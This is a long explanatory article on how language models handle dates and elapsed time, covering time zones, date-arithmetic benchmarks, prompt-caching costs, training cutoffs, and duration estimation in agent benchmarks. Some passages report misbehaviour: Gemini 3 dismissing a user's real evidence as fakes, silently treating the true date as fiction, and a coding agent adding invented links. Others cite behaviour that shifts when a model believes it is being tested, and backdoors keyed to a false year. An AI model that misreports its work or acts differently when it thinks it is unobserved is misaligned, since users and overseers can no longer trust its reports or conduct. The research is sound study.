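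Offsets matter even for someone who never travels. In most of Europe, the clocks go back an hour early on 25 October 2026, and the offset in Berlin changes from +02:00 to +01:00. Suppose a job starts at 01:30+02:00 and ends at 03:30+01:00. Subtracting the local times gives two hours, but converting them to UTC first gives a different answer:

start: 01:30 − 2 hours = 23:30 UTC on 24 October

end: 03:30 − 1 hour = 02:30 UTC on 25 October

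The job took three hours because the clocks went back that night and the hour between 2 and 3 a.m. happened twice. A log line stamped 02:30 could come from either hour if it has no UTC offset, even if it names the time zone as "Europe/Berlin". The name is still useful for planning, because software can use it to look up the offset for a future date.

A harness can avoid most of these problems by giving the model both UTC and local time. UTC is better for working out durations, and local time is better for understanding phrases like "tomorrow morning". *codex-quiet-clock* gives both. In one of its sample readings, the time is 06:18 on 3 May in UTC but 23:18 on 2 May in Los Angeles, so "tomorrow" would mean a different date in each.

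### Date arithmetic with and without code

A model with two correct timestamps still has to calculate the interval between them. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests seven models on calculations with dates and times, including clock changes, unusual offsets such as Kathmandu's +05:45, and numbered weeks. One example is adding a minute to 1:59 a.m. on a night when the clocks go forward, which gives 3:00 a.m. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly.

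The table shows results for 500 everyday-language questions that a language model wrote and people checked. It leaves out a seventh model, which mostly repeated its prompt when it had no format instructions.

| Model | Correct with a minimal prompt | Correct with the answer format and time rules explained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8% | 63.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.0% | 45.0% |
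| Mistral 7B | 17.0% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2% | 13.2% |

Some of the low scores in the first column reflect badly formatted answers. But with the explanation, Phi-4 and Gemma put every answer in a valid format and still got more than half of them wrong, so formatting was not the main problem. Eight worked examples helped Qwen much more than the explanation did, raising its score to 51.8%.

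Training on about 60,000 computer-generated exercises raised the open models' scores to between 75% and 87% on new exercises of the same kind. The models scored only 37% to 45% on the everyday questions, which suggests that they learned the style of the exercises better than the rules of the calendar.

These models are small and well behind the current leaders. They could not run code, and the experimenters limited each answer to 128 tokens, which leaves little room for intermediate steps. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a leading model would perform.

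Simple date addition is also easier in code. *PRIMETIME* (2025) asks models to add 250 days to a date, an operation it describes as trivial in any programming language. Counting 250 days from 15 March 2024, for example, means passing the ends of eight months of varying length to reach 20 November. Small models can learn a limited version of the task. After training on additions of one to ten days, their accuracy ranged from 39% to 100%, depending on the size of the training set.

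*SPAN* (2025) compares direct answers with code on a harder task, converting dates between the Gregorian calendar and other calendars. Models that reasoned at length before answering still did not perform well enough, and retrieving reference text for them made little difference. The experimenters then built an agent that wrote and ran a short program using a calendar-conversion tool. They found this approach robust and efficient.

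Code removes the mental arithmetic, but the model still has to set up the calculation correctly. For the Berlin job, a Python program that attaches the same "Europe/Berlin" time zone to both times and subtracts them gives two hours, because Python ignores the offsets when both times share a time zone object. Converting both times to UTC first gives the correct answer, three hours. A model that omits this conversion will get the wrong result every time.

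### The cost of frequent readings

A harness could put the exact time at the top of the context and update it before every call, but this would be expensive. Prompt caching makes long conversations much cheaper by letting a provider save the model's internal results for the start of a context and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text. The saved result for each token depends on all the tokens before it, so if the time at the top changes, the model has to process everything after it again.

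Suppose a context has *N* tokens from earlier requests, the time appears after the first *s* of them, and cached tokens cost a fraction *r* of the normal price. Updating the time in place costs about

*rs* + (*N* − *s*)

in units of one uncached token. Leaving the old text alone and adding a reading of *k* tokens at the end costs

*rN* + *k*

Suppose the history is 100,000 tokens long, a clock reading takes 20 tokens, and cached tokens are billed at one tenth of the normal price. The first method, with the reading placed after token 200, costs as much as 99,820 full-price tokens, while the second costs as much as 10,020. A line that gives only the date causes much less trouble because it changes once a day.

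OpenClaw leaves the time out of its system prompt for this reason. The prompt contains only the time zone and an instruction to call the `session_status` tool when the agent needs the current date or time. Codex avoids the problem by adding new readings to the end of the history.

To keep the cache valid, the harness has to leave old clock readings where they are. Deleting outdated reminders to save space would change the earlier text and lose the cached results from that point on. A label such as "3 hours ago" on an old message would cause the same problem because it would need regular updates, whereas a label that gives the time since the previous message, such as "+30s", never changes.

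Each reading at the end uses few tokens, but the readings accumulate. At 20 tokens each, reminders before every call add 10,000 tokens over 500 calls, while reminders every five calls add 2,000. *Time-Aware Agents* recommends a reminder every 5 or 10 calls when tokens are limited. A clock tool takes up little space until the model uses it, but each use requires another call to the model.

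## Working out today's date without a clock

Some harnesses supply neither a date nor a clock tool, so the model has to guess the date from its training and any clues in the conversation. If the conversation has no clues, models tend to name a year close to their training cutoff, the date after which their training data contains little or nothing.

### The year a model names

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains the base model on example requests and responses so that it behaves like an assistant. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) looked for an encoding of the current year at both stages, mostly in OLMo 2, a family of models whose public training data runs to 2023.

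One test infers a model's current year from its verb tenses, without asking for the date. Experimenters give the model a phrase such as "In 1960 there" and compare the probability that the next word is "was" or "were" with the probability that it is "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the past tense is less likely counts as the model's current year. Across 13 base models, that year differed from the training cutoff by about 10 months on average. Text written before the cutoff mostly uses the past tense for earlier years and the present or future for later ones, and the models reproduce this pattern.

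The other test is to ask the model what year it is, and the base models did badly on it. The smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across ten wordings. Fine-tuning brought every answer to 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning examples. When the experimenters repeated the fine-tuning with every year moved forward by 200, the model answered 2223. When they removed every example that contained a year, it answered 2021. An assistant that gives its cutoff year as the current one is therefore largely repeating the year presented as current in its fine-tuning examples.

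Some questions don't prompt a model to work out the date even that far. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* reports that GPT-4.1 answered yes to the question in the title, and also yes when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. A person would assume that "December" meant last December.

### Why the cutoff may come out too early

People keep writing about an event for years after it happens. If a model's training data ends in January, it includes only a few weeks of writing about an event from the previous month, but two years of writing about an event from two years earlier. A model that estimated when its data ends from the amount of text about each period would choose too early a date.

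Anthropic publishes two dates for this reason. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information up to July 2025, but describes the model's knowledge as most extensive and reliable only up to January 2025. The gap varies between models. Anthropic's *Models overview* later listed one model with both dates in January 2026 and another with dates five months apart.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured how models' knowledge thins as their training cutoff approaches. It asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and scored each answer from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Its knowledge became patchier almost two years before its official cutoff of January 2025, possibly because later training stages used less data. By contrast, xAI's Grok-4 stayed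 close to 1.7 until late 2024. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) found that every model it tested declined faster on events after September 2021. It suggests that many training collections over-represent the years before that date, and that more websites began to block data-gathering programs after ChatGPT appeared.

Outdated web pages add to the problem, and *Knowledge cutoffs* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) explains that even a recent crawl contains them. *Dated Data* (Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimates a model's "effective cutoff" for a source by finding the month whose version of the text the model predicts best. This matched the official cutoff for New York Times articles but could be much earlier for Wikipedia. For the first OLMo model, the effective cutoff for Wikipedia was early 2020, three years before the data ended.

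Models also give early dates when asked for their own cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues list 23 models whose developers have published a cutoff. Seventeen gave an earlier date than the developer, and the other six gave the same date. Grok-4's answer was about a year early. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, nearly three years before its official cutoff of July 2024. September 2021 was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, so gpt-oss-120b may have been repeating old ChatGPT answers from its training data.

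### From the cutoff to the present

Even the correct cutoff is a poor guess at today's date, because nobody outside the developer can use a model until its release. If *L* is the time from cutoff to release and people use the model evenly over a period *U*, then

expected date = cutoff + *L* + *U*/2

Suppose a model's training data ends on 31 January 2025, the model is released eight months later, and people use it for a year. The average conversation then takes place 14 months after the cutoff (8 + 6), at the end of March 2026. Three months of use fall in 2025 and nine in 2026, so a model that always gave the year as 2026 would be right 75% of the time, compared with 25% for one that gave its cutoff year. If the model placed its cutoff six months too early, adding 14 months would give the end of September 2025, when it was released.

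Both *L* and *U* vary. In the dates that Pęzik and colleagues collected, the wait for release was about four months for Claude Sonnet 4 and thirteen for gpt-oss-120b. A company can retire a model it hosts, but people may run a downloaded one for years. A range therefore reflects the uncertainty better than a single date, and in the example it would run from October 2025 to September 2026.

Clues in the conversation can narrow the range of possible dates. If the user pastes in a genuine log line from 10 June 2026, the conversation cannot be earlier than that, so the range shrinks to less than four months, with its midpoint in early August. A log line from 2019 would barely narrow the range, because people often discuss old files.

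### How models arrange calendar years

A model's training also affects how it compares one year with another. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a million ratings per model. They then tried to predict the ratings from three measures of distance. One was the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers, and another was the number of digits that differ. The third measured each year *i* by its distance from a reference year *R*:

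*d*(*i*, *j*) = |log|*R* − *i*| − log|*R* − *j*||

for two years on the same side of *R*, with a plus sign in place of the middle minus for years on opposite sides. With *R* set to 2025, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is log 20 − log 10, or 0.69. The distance between 1615 and 1625 is log 410 − log 400, or 0.025, about 28 times smaller for the same ten years.

The third measure predicted the ratings best in most models, and larger models showed the pattern more clearly. When Li and colleagues asked about "numbers" instead of "years", the ordinary logarithmic measure usually predicted the ratings best, so the word "year" affected how models answered. Models also rated future years as more alike than past ones.

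The location of the reference point is less certain, because Li and colleagues fixed it at 2025 instead of fitting it to the ratings. They also estimated it separately by finding where neighbouring years looked least alike. This gave 2024 for GPT-4o and 2020 for the largest Qwen2.5 model, but 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B. Li and colleagues warn that other properties of the numbers also influence these estimates.

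The researchers also looked for neurons that respond much more strongly to a number labelled as a year than to the same number labelled as a number. In most of the ten open models, these made up 0.67% to 1.71% of the neurons examined. In the larger models, the average activity of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest at a fairly recent year and rose roughly with the logarithm of the distance from that year. The fit varied a lot. In the best layer of the largest Qwen model, logarithmic distance from 2025 explained about 76% of the variation in activity for past years.

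This evidence is correlational, since Li and colleagues did not alter the neurons to see whether the ratings changed. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in OLMo 2's internal activity that distinguishes past years from future ones, and they did intervene on it. When they copied its value from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the verb tense switched to match the first year.

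The compression resembles the proportional errors of animal timers, but it may have a simpler source, since far more text distinguishes 2015 from 2016 than 1615 from 1616. Li and colleagues found a similar structure in separate models that represent texts as points in space, where distant years also cluster together.

The model is only comparing labels in its prompt, so it would give the same ratings on the day of its release and three years later. It is not sensing elapsed time, which would need a process that keeps running, like an animal's internal timer.

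### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model what year it was. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account, in which the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025". Karpathy showed it articles, images and search results, but it replied that they were AI-generated fakes and pointed to small details in the thumbnails as proof. He then noticed that the Google Search tool was off. With search on, the model accepted the date, and BusinessGhana reports that it wrote "My internal clock was wrong."

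Gemini 3 seems to have insisted it was still 2024 because its training data reportedly ended that year. But Karpathy suspected that the early version had an outdated system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, it gave the model another reason to reject what its user said about the date.

In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair describes asking the model to edit a newsletter about recent AI news. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but in its visible reasoning the model treated the date as part of a fictional scenario and doubted that GPT-5 existed. It then returned the edits without mentioning any of this.

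*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) reports the same habit in February 2026. Asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini 3.0 Pro correctly named Pete Hegseth, but wrote in its reasoning that the news reports behind the answer suggested "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it considered whether the system clock was wrong. According to the paper, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but used much extra reasoning to do so.

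Users on Google's developer forum have reported worse results. In January 2026, raoul described showing a model a log from that year in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)*, and the model treated the date as a bug. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a coding agent that added invented links to a website and wrote in its explanation that 2026 had not happened yet. The problem predates Gemini 3. In March 2025, a user in *Time craziness from the past* told Gemini 2.5 the date, and it called a screenshot of the user's phone "hypothetical".

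These are individual reports, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since studied the problem systematically, using 800 requests to summarize documents from 2026. The team found what it calls "date confusion" in Gemini 3 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. To find the cause, it fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training set. Date confusion appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the example responses, but not when the responses came from OLMo's own data.

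Using Gemini's responses only for prompts that mention dates was enough to produce the confusion, and replacing only those responses with OLMo's removed it. Deleting those examples instead had almost no effect, apparently because the model generalized from Gemini's other responses. To fix this, developers probably need to add examples that handle recent dates well.

Blair had suspected that reinforcement learning on too many tests was the cause. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* instead traces most of Gemini's safety-related traits to pre-training and fine-tuning. The example responses used in fine-tuning could still pass on habits that the model that wrote them learned through reinforcement learning.

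One reader of the DeepMind study ran a quick test and also found date disbelief in Google's open Gemma models, though not much more than in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. None of these reports covers Google's newest model, Gemini 4, so it is unclear whether that model has the same problem.

### When a stated date deserves doubt

A model has some reason to question the date it is given, because people do give models false dates. Van Adrichem and colleagues put every year from 1900 to 2250 into system prompts. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues prompted models to act as if their knowledge ended earlier than it did. A false year can also be an attack if someone has trained the model to misbehave when it is given that year.

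However, a believable date is still probably true. Suppose one prompt in twenty gives a false date, true dates fall evenly across the model's year of use, and false dates are spread evenly over twenty years that include it. For any particular date within the year of use, the odds that it is true are

(0.95 / 0.05) × (1/365) / (1/7300) = 19 × 20 = 380 to 1

If testers always picked dates from the year of use, the factor of 20 would disappear, but the odds would still be 19 to 1. A model that assumes the present date is its training cutoff does not reach those odds, because it starts by treating every true date as nearly impossible.

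The cutoff is more useful as a lower limit. A model whose training data covers events in 2024 can safely conclude that a 1988 date in its prompt is false or part of a game, but it should expect dates one or two years after its cutoff. If a clock reading in that range conflicts with the model's own estimate, the model should use the reading. It can normally take a user's word for the date too, and check with a clock or search tool when a mistake would have serious consequences. If it has no such tool, it should tell the user which date it is assuming.

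The model should also expect real news from after its cutoff to be unfamiliar. An article about a product it doesn't know could be real or invented, so unfamiliarity alone is not evidence of forgery and was not a good enough reason to reject Karpathy's articles.

If the model still suspects a test, it should act as though the consequences were real. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* found that Gemini took fewer unethical actions when it reasoned that it was in a safety test, but more unethical actions when it reasoned that it was in a puzzle or a test of ability. A model that dismisses the present as a made-up scenario may therefore take less care with a real user's files or money.

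## Estimating elapsed time from the conversation itself

A model can't use its training cutoff to estimate how long a pause or a job lasted within a conversation. If the messages have no timestamps, it has to estimate this from the amount of text, the kind of work the text describes and any times a program happened to print.

### Converting tokens to seconds

Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that language models use the amount of text as a measure of time. Their Token-Time Hypothesis holds that models treat tokens as units of time and infer how much time has passed from the length and order of the text. The conversion is

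wall-clock time = number of tokens × seconds per token

A response of 1,000 tokens takes 12.5 seconds to generate at 80 tokens a second and 50 seconds at 20 tokens a second. If a model runs at the slower speed, an estimate based on the faster one will be a quarter of the true time, even if the token count is exact.

Small models are poor at counting the tokens in their own writing. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small open models write summaries of 100 to 400 tokens, then gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked how long it was. The errors grew with the length of the text. The researchers then had software insert a running count at the end of each sentence while a model was writing to a target length. This reduced Qwen3-8B's average distance from the target from 52 tokens to 23. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved on this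 measure only when its prompt also contained a worked example.

Converting token counts into elapsed time also requires a fairly steady rate, and users don't produce text at one. A 20-token message that took ten minutes averages 30 seconds per token, while 3,000 tokens pasted in one second average about 0.0003 seconds per token, 90,000 times less.

The formula gives zero seconds for an idle period because no tokens arrive, and it badly underestimates the running time of a slow tool that prints only a line or two. If the harness drops the model's earlier reasoning from the context, the formula also omits some of the time the model spent generating text, because those tokens are no longer there to count.

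After a break, many agents look up the time instead of estimating it. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, four agents with visible reasoning called the clock tool in 93.5% of responses when the user's message didn't give the date, and in 17.9% when it did. A fifth agent, without visible reasoning, called the tool only once in 42 responses to messages that didn't give the date.

### Judging which response took longer

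Wang and colleagues tested their hypothesis on 300 pairs of chatbot responses from a public collection. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt but differed greatly in length. Six models had to decide which response had taken longer to generate, under six conditions that gave them different information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Information given | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | QwQ-32B |
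|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two conversations only | 66.8 | 79.7 | 91.3 | 83.8 | 87.9 | 91.5 |
| A hint that time is proportional to tokens | 71.2 | 83.0 | 93.2 | 84.5 | 92.3 | 94.8 |
| The hint and the token counts | 92.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Timestamps that agree with length | 80.9 | 76.8 | 93.5 | 96.6 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Timestamps that conflict with length | 26.8 | 47.7 | 74.0 | 82.5 | 98.0 | 99.2 |
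| Conflicting timestamps and the token counts | 12.9 | 16.3 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 94.3 | 99.1 |

In the first three conditions, the prompt stated that one model had written both responses at a constant speed, so the longer response was the correct answer. In the other three, timestamps for the start and finish of each response determined the correct answer. Wang and colleagues call the conflicting timestamps "misleading" because they made the longer response the quicker one, but a model had to follow them to answer correctly.

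Without any extra information, the models did fairly well. In about 26% to 44% of cases, they explained their choice by the content, such as the difficulty of the topic, rather than by length. For five of the six models, these answers were less accurate than the ones that cited length.

The models differed most when the prompt contained both conflicting timestamps and token counts. Qwen 2.5 7B was right only 12.9% of the time, usually picking the longer text despite the timestamps, while QwQ-32B was right 99.1% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B cited the timestamps in 65% of its explanations, but only 24% of those answers were correct. QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek model are reasoning models, and working through the problem at length before answering probably helped them subtract the times correctly.

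The experiment doesn't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that language models "can perceive the passage of time", because the models were only reading finished text that other models had written. Nobody measured how long the responses had taken. When the prompt says that the speed was constant, the models can answer by finding the longer text, and when it includes timestamps, they can subtract two pairs of times and compare the results. The models were never asked for a number of seconds. They date from 2024 and early 2025, and the reasoning models' scores suggest that current models would find the task easy.

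The same researchers found that models often write less when a user is in a hurry or a simulated bomb is counting down. But they point out that models may simply associate "quick" with "brief", which requires no estimate of time.

### Estimating how long a finished run took

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) is a benchmark that measures real durations. It uses 222 tasks selected from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice science questions to rebuilding a program from its compiled version and training a small language model. The main experiments use three agents, each in its maker's own harness and at maximum reasoning effort: Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

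Each run starts in a new, isolated software environment with the files, tools and network access that the original benchmark provides. The experimenters removed the benchmarks' time limits, so the agent normally decides when it has finished. A timer outside the environment starts when the agent receives the task and stops when its session ends. The agent can't see or change this timer, but it can check the time with its own tools. For the two question sets that come without tools, the experimenters supplied a clock.

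AgentTime tests whether an agent can forecast how long a task will take it, estimate afterwards how long the task took, and work for as long as a user asked, an ability called duration-following. To score estimates, it uses the typical deviation, the geometric mean of the factor by which they miss in either direction:

typical deviation = exp(average of |ln(estimate / actual time)|)

Suppose an agent reports 20 minutes for one 10-minute run and 5 minutes for another. It is wrong by a factor of 2 each time, so its typical deviation is 2. Averaging the ratios of reported to actual time, 2 and 0.5, would give 1.25 and make the estimates look more accurate than they are.

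The experiment on retrospective estimates covered 23 tasks. Ten came from CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of published research, ten were science questions from GPQA Diamond, and three came from TUA-Bench, which tests the use of a command line. The experimenters took each agent's finished run and asked how many minutes it had taken, under five conditions that removed information about time in stages:

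| Condition | What the model received | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A copy of the finished session | The usual tools and one that reports elapsed time |
| Native | A copy of the finished session | The usual tools |
| Context-only | A copy of the finished session | None |
| Replay | A transcript rebuilt from the session log, including the reasoning | None |
| Scrubbed | The rebuilt transcript without timestamps, other explicit time cues or reasoning | None |

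They collected two independent answers per task in each condition, or 46 for each agent. The estimates were almost exact in the oracle condition and changed little across the next three. Accuracy dropped sharply with the scrubbed transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol's typical deviation rose from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.38. For a 30-minute run, a factor of 1.07 means an answer of about 28 or 32 minutes, while a factor of 5.38 means less than 6 minutes or more than two and a half hours.

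With the time cues removed, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were both typically off by a factor of about 2.6. This was 2.5 times Astra's previous figure but only 1.9 times Fable's, because Fable had already been off by a factor of about 1.4 with the cues in place.

Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from the ten science questions. Without them, the typical deviations on scrubbed transcripts were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. Because the measure averages logarithms, we can work out the deviation *D* on the questions alone. For Sol,

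ln 5.38 = (10/23) ln *D* + (13/23) ln 1.7

which gives a *D* of about 24. The same calculation gives about 6 for Astra and between 3 and 4 for Fable.

The questions were probably so hard to time because an agent answering one mostly reasons and makes few tool calls. Without the reasoning, the transcript contains little more than a question and an answer, which could have taken twenty seconds or ten minutes. The result is also harder to interpret because the scrubbing removed both the clock readings and much of the model's own text, and either loss could have caused the errors.

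It is also unclear how the agents spent their time on these questions. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko write in their description of the method that the runs had no requested duration, but in their introduction they attribute most of the increase in error to "short questions padded to the requested time". If the agents padded their runs by waiting, the scrubbed transcripts might not show it, and then no reader could have estimated the time correctly.

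Astra also gave no number in 29 of its 46 first replies to scrubbed transcripts, compared with 8 for Fable and none for Sol, which had the largest errors. When a model gave no number, the experimenters asked once more for a best estimate, so Astra's figure of about 2.6 includes many guesses that it made only after the second request.

### Time cues in transcripts

In preliminary studies with mostly earlier models, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko searched the logs of agents' runs for anything that could reveal the time. Every log contained at least one of these cues:

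- Durations that tools report, such as "Finished in 2.34s" after a set of tests.
- Dates and times in file listings, build logs and the history of code changes.
- The agent's own remarks, such as "this should take about ten minutes".

Many agents searched their transcripts for clock readings, but these often give only a minimum elapsed time. If an agent created one file at 21:41 and another at 22:03, at least 22 minutes passed, but the run may have started well before the first file and continued after the second. Adding up the durations of tools that ran one after another also underestimates the total, because it leaves out the time the model spent generating text. The agent also has to know which files it created, since a file supplied with the task may be months old.

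The agent's remarks are less reliable, because "about ten minutes" may be a forecast that nobody checked. The forecast stays in the context and can later be mistaken for a record of what happened. The forty-minute estimate in the video example could mislead the assistant in the same way.

The length of the transcript is also a cue to elapsed time. In a preliminary study of 200 runs each in Claude Code and Codex, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared the logarithm of the number of visible events in each transcript with the logarithm of the runtime. The correlation was 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex, so the event count accounted for about 83% of the variation in log runtime in Claude Code but only 27% in Codex. An event can be a one-second file listing or a long test, so the count predicts runtime well only if the mix of events is similar from run to run.

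The agents' own estimates after a run had correlations of 0.86 and 0.48 with runtime, slightly lower than those of the event count. An agent that knew only the number of events could do this well. In Claude Code, where the event count had a correlation of 0.91 with runtime, such an agent's estimates would need a correlation of about 0.95 with the event count (0.95 × 0.91 ≈ 0.86). This doesn't prove that the agents were counting events. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko say that the figures do not establish whether the estimates contain anything beyond transcript length.

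A correlation also doesn't show whether the estimates are accurate. An agent that always reported three times the true duration would have a perfect correlation and a typical deviation of 3.

Ordinary chats contain far fewer of these cues, so the small errors in AgentTime's first four conditions do not carry over to them. A conversation about a recipe, for example, has no build logs or test reports. Even in the video example, the program's first lines of output might show when the conversion began, but not when the user returned. To learn that, the assistant would have to run a new command that prints the current time.

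### Do models have an inner sense of duration?

Some of the results above could suggest that a model can track how long it has been working. The identical-text argument rules out the model measuring seconds directly, but it might keep an internal count of its tokens and convert that count to time using a token rate it learned in training.

Some evidence suggests that models represent their progress through a response. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's internal activations, to predict how many tokens remained in its response. On school mathematics problems, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was off by about 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made responses longer, and subtracting it made them shorter.

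In another small model, a probe's prediction of the number of remaining tokens rose by an average of 73 when the model wrote "Wait", a sign that it was about to reconsider. Merzouk and colleagues caution that the probe may be responding only to the word itself. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's activations also indicate roughly what fraction of its reasoning it has completed, though less clearly when the reasoning is long.

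These studies measure progress in tokens or as a fraction of the whole, and the activations would be the same whether the model generated 20 tokens a second or 80. The studies also don't show that a model can use this information to say how long it has been working. Xiao and colleagues found that models misjudged the length of their own text, and Garikaparthi found that models without timing information were often far off when estimating how long they had just taken.

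After the scrubbing, the agents' estimates for the longer tasks were off by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.0, which is the best evidence in AgentTime that they use something beyond clock readings. But the transcripts still showed which programs the agent had run, and general knowledge of how long such programs take may be enough to produce estimates this close. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that models could learn this from timestamped tool calls in their training data or rely on assumptions about generation speed. They say their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

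A model's comments on how long something felt are also weak evidence. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) asked 14 models and 60 people to read pairs of short stories about events of equal length and choose which event felt longer. In one pair, a character named Emily spends an evening either doing chores or watching a ceiling fan. For stories of this type, people chose the empty period as feeling longer to the character 70% of the time, and the models did so 84% of the time on average. The models reproduced every illusion that people showed, usually more strongly. Bao and Srikumar interpret the models' answers as predictions of what would feel longer to a person, not as the output of an internal timer.

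An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the clock readings, the amount of text and the real time independently. The experimenters would start with a finished run of known length and alter one of the three at a time. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the model's estimates:

| Change to the run | If the model reads clock cues | If it converts a token count | If it senses seconds |
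|---|---|---|---|
| Double every logged time interval | Estimate doubles | No change | No change |
| Double the model's text in the same real time, without clock cues | No change | Estimate roughly doubles | No change |
| Double the real time with identical text, without clock cues | No change | No change | Estimate doubles |

The last change is a check on the experiment when the model receives only text. The estimates should differ only by chance, so a consistent increase would mean that a time cue had reached the model in some other way.

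Doubling the text would not show whether the model has an internal count or bases its estimate on the length of the transcript. The experimenters could test this by looking for a direction in the model's activations that represents the number of tokens so far. They could then shift the activations along that direction, leave the text unchanged and ask the model how long the run took. If the estimate rose and fell with the shift, the model would be using an internal count.

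Researchers testing whether a model has an inner sense of time should also give the same transcripts to an unrelated model. If that model estimated the durations just as well, the first model's accuracy would not be evidence of an inner sense, because the text alone would have been enough to produce the estimates.

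## Predicting how long its own work will take

Before a task starts, there is no transcript to search for time cues. A forecast has to rest on the task description and on what the model learned in training. The running time to predict is roughly

*T* = *N*/*v* + *D*

where *N* is the number of tokens the model will generate, *v* is its speed in tokens per second and *D* is the time it will spend waiting for tools and for the service that runs it. If an agent generates 12,000 tokens at 60 a second and runs three sets of tests that take 100 seconds each, it needs 200 + 300 seconds, or a little over eight minutes.

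The task description gives the model some idea of *N*. The model normally can't see its own speed, and Garikaparthi points out that some providers now offer the same model at more than one speed. For *D*, the model may know from training that large builds take minutes, but not how fast a particular machine is.

*N* and *D* also depend on when the agent decides it has finished. In the ProgramBench benchmark, agents rebuild a program from its compiled version. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped after about 30 minutes on these tasks, almost regardless of the program, while Anthropic's Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes.

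Even on the same task, the amount of work an agent does varies from run to run. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times per problem. The longest of the four runs, measured in tokens, typically used about twice as many as the shortest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. If running times vary about as much, even a forecaster that knew the median time for every task would typically be off by a factor of about 1.3.

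### Forecasts for tasks that take seconds

Garikaparthi tested four models on 68 short tasks, including coding, summaries, stories and reasoning problems. GPT-5 and GPT-4o ran through OpenAI's online service, and two small open models ran on local hardware. Each model predicted how long a task would take, then did it while a timer ran. Responses took about 1 to 90 seconds.

| Model | Median of forecast ÷ actual time | Correlation with actual time | Hard pairs in the right order | Counter-intuitive pairs in the right order |
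|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.55 | 12 of 26 | 2 of 11 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.35 | 15 of 26 | 6 of 11 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | Not significant | 12 of 26 | 5 of 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | Not significant | 14 of 26 | 5 of 11 |

The small models' median forecasts were too short, so the overestimation that Garikaparthi reports as general applies only to the two OpenAI models. OLMo's ratio of forecast to actual time fell from 1.79 on easy tasks to 0.39 on very hard ones because its forecasts varied less than the actual times.

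GPT-5's forecasts were more accurate at high reasoning effort, where the median ratio of predicted to actual time was 3.8, compared with 7.8 at the minimal setting. Garikaparthi attributes this to the model taking longer to answer, which brought the actual times closer to forecasts that had been far too long.

The last two columns come from a test of whether models can at least tell which of two tasks will take them longer. The models were nearly always right about random pairs, in which one task often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi therefore built 26 pairs that were harder to judge, including 11 in which the task labeled as harder finished sooner. In one of these, the beginner's programming exercise FizzBuzz took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables took 20.3 seconds.

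A model guessing at random would get two or fewer of the 11 pairs right only 3.3% of the time, so GPT-5's result looks worse than chance. But if all four models were guessing, the probability that at least one would do this badly is about 12%. In four of the pairs, the two times also differed by less than 8%. GPT-5 probably relies on the rule that harder tasks take longer, which works well on random pairs, but Garikaparthi chose these pairs because the rule fails on them.

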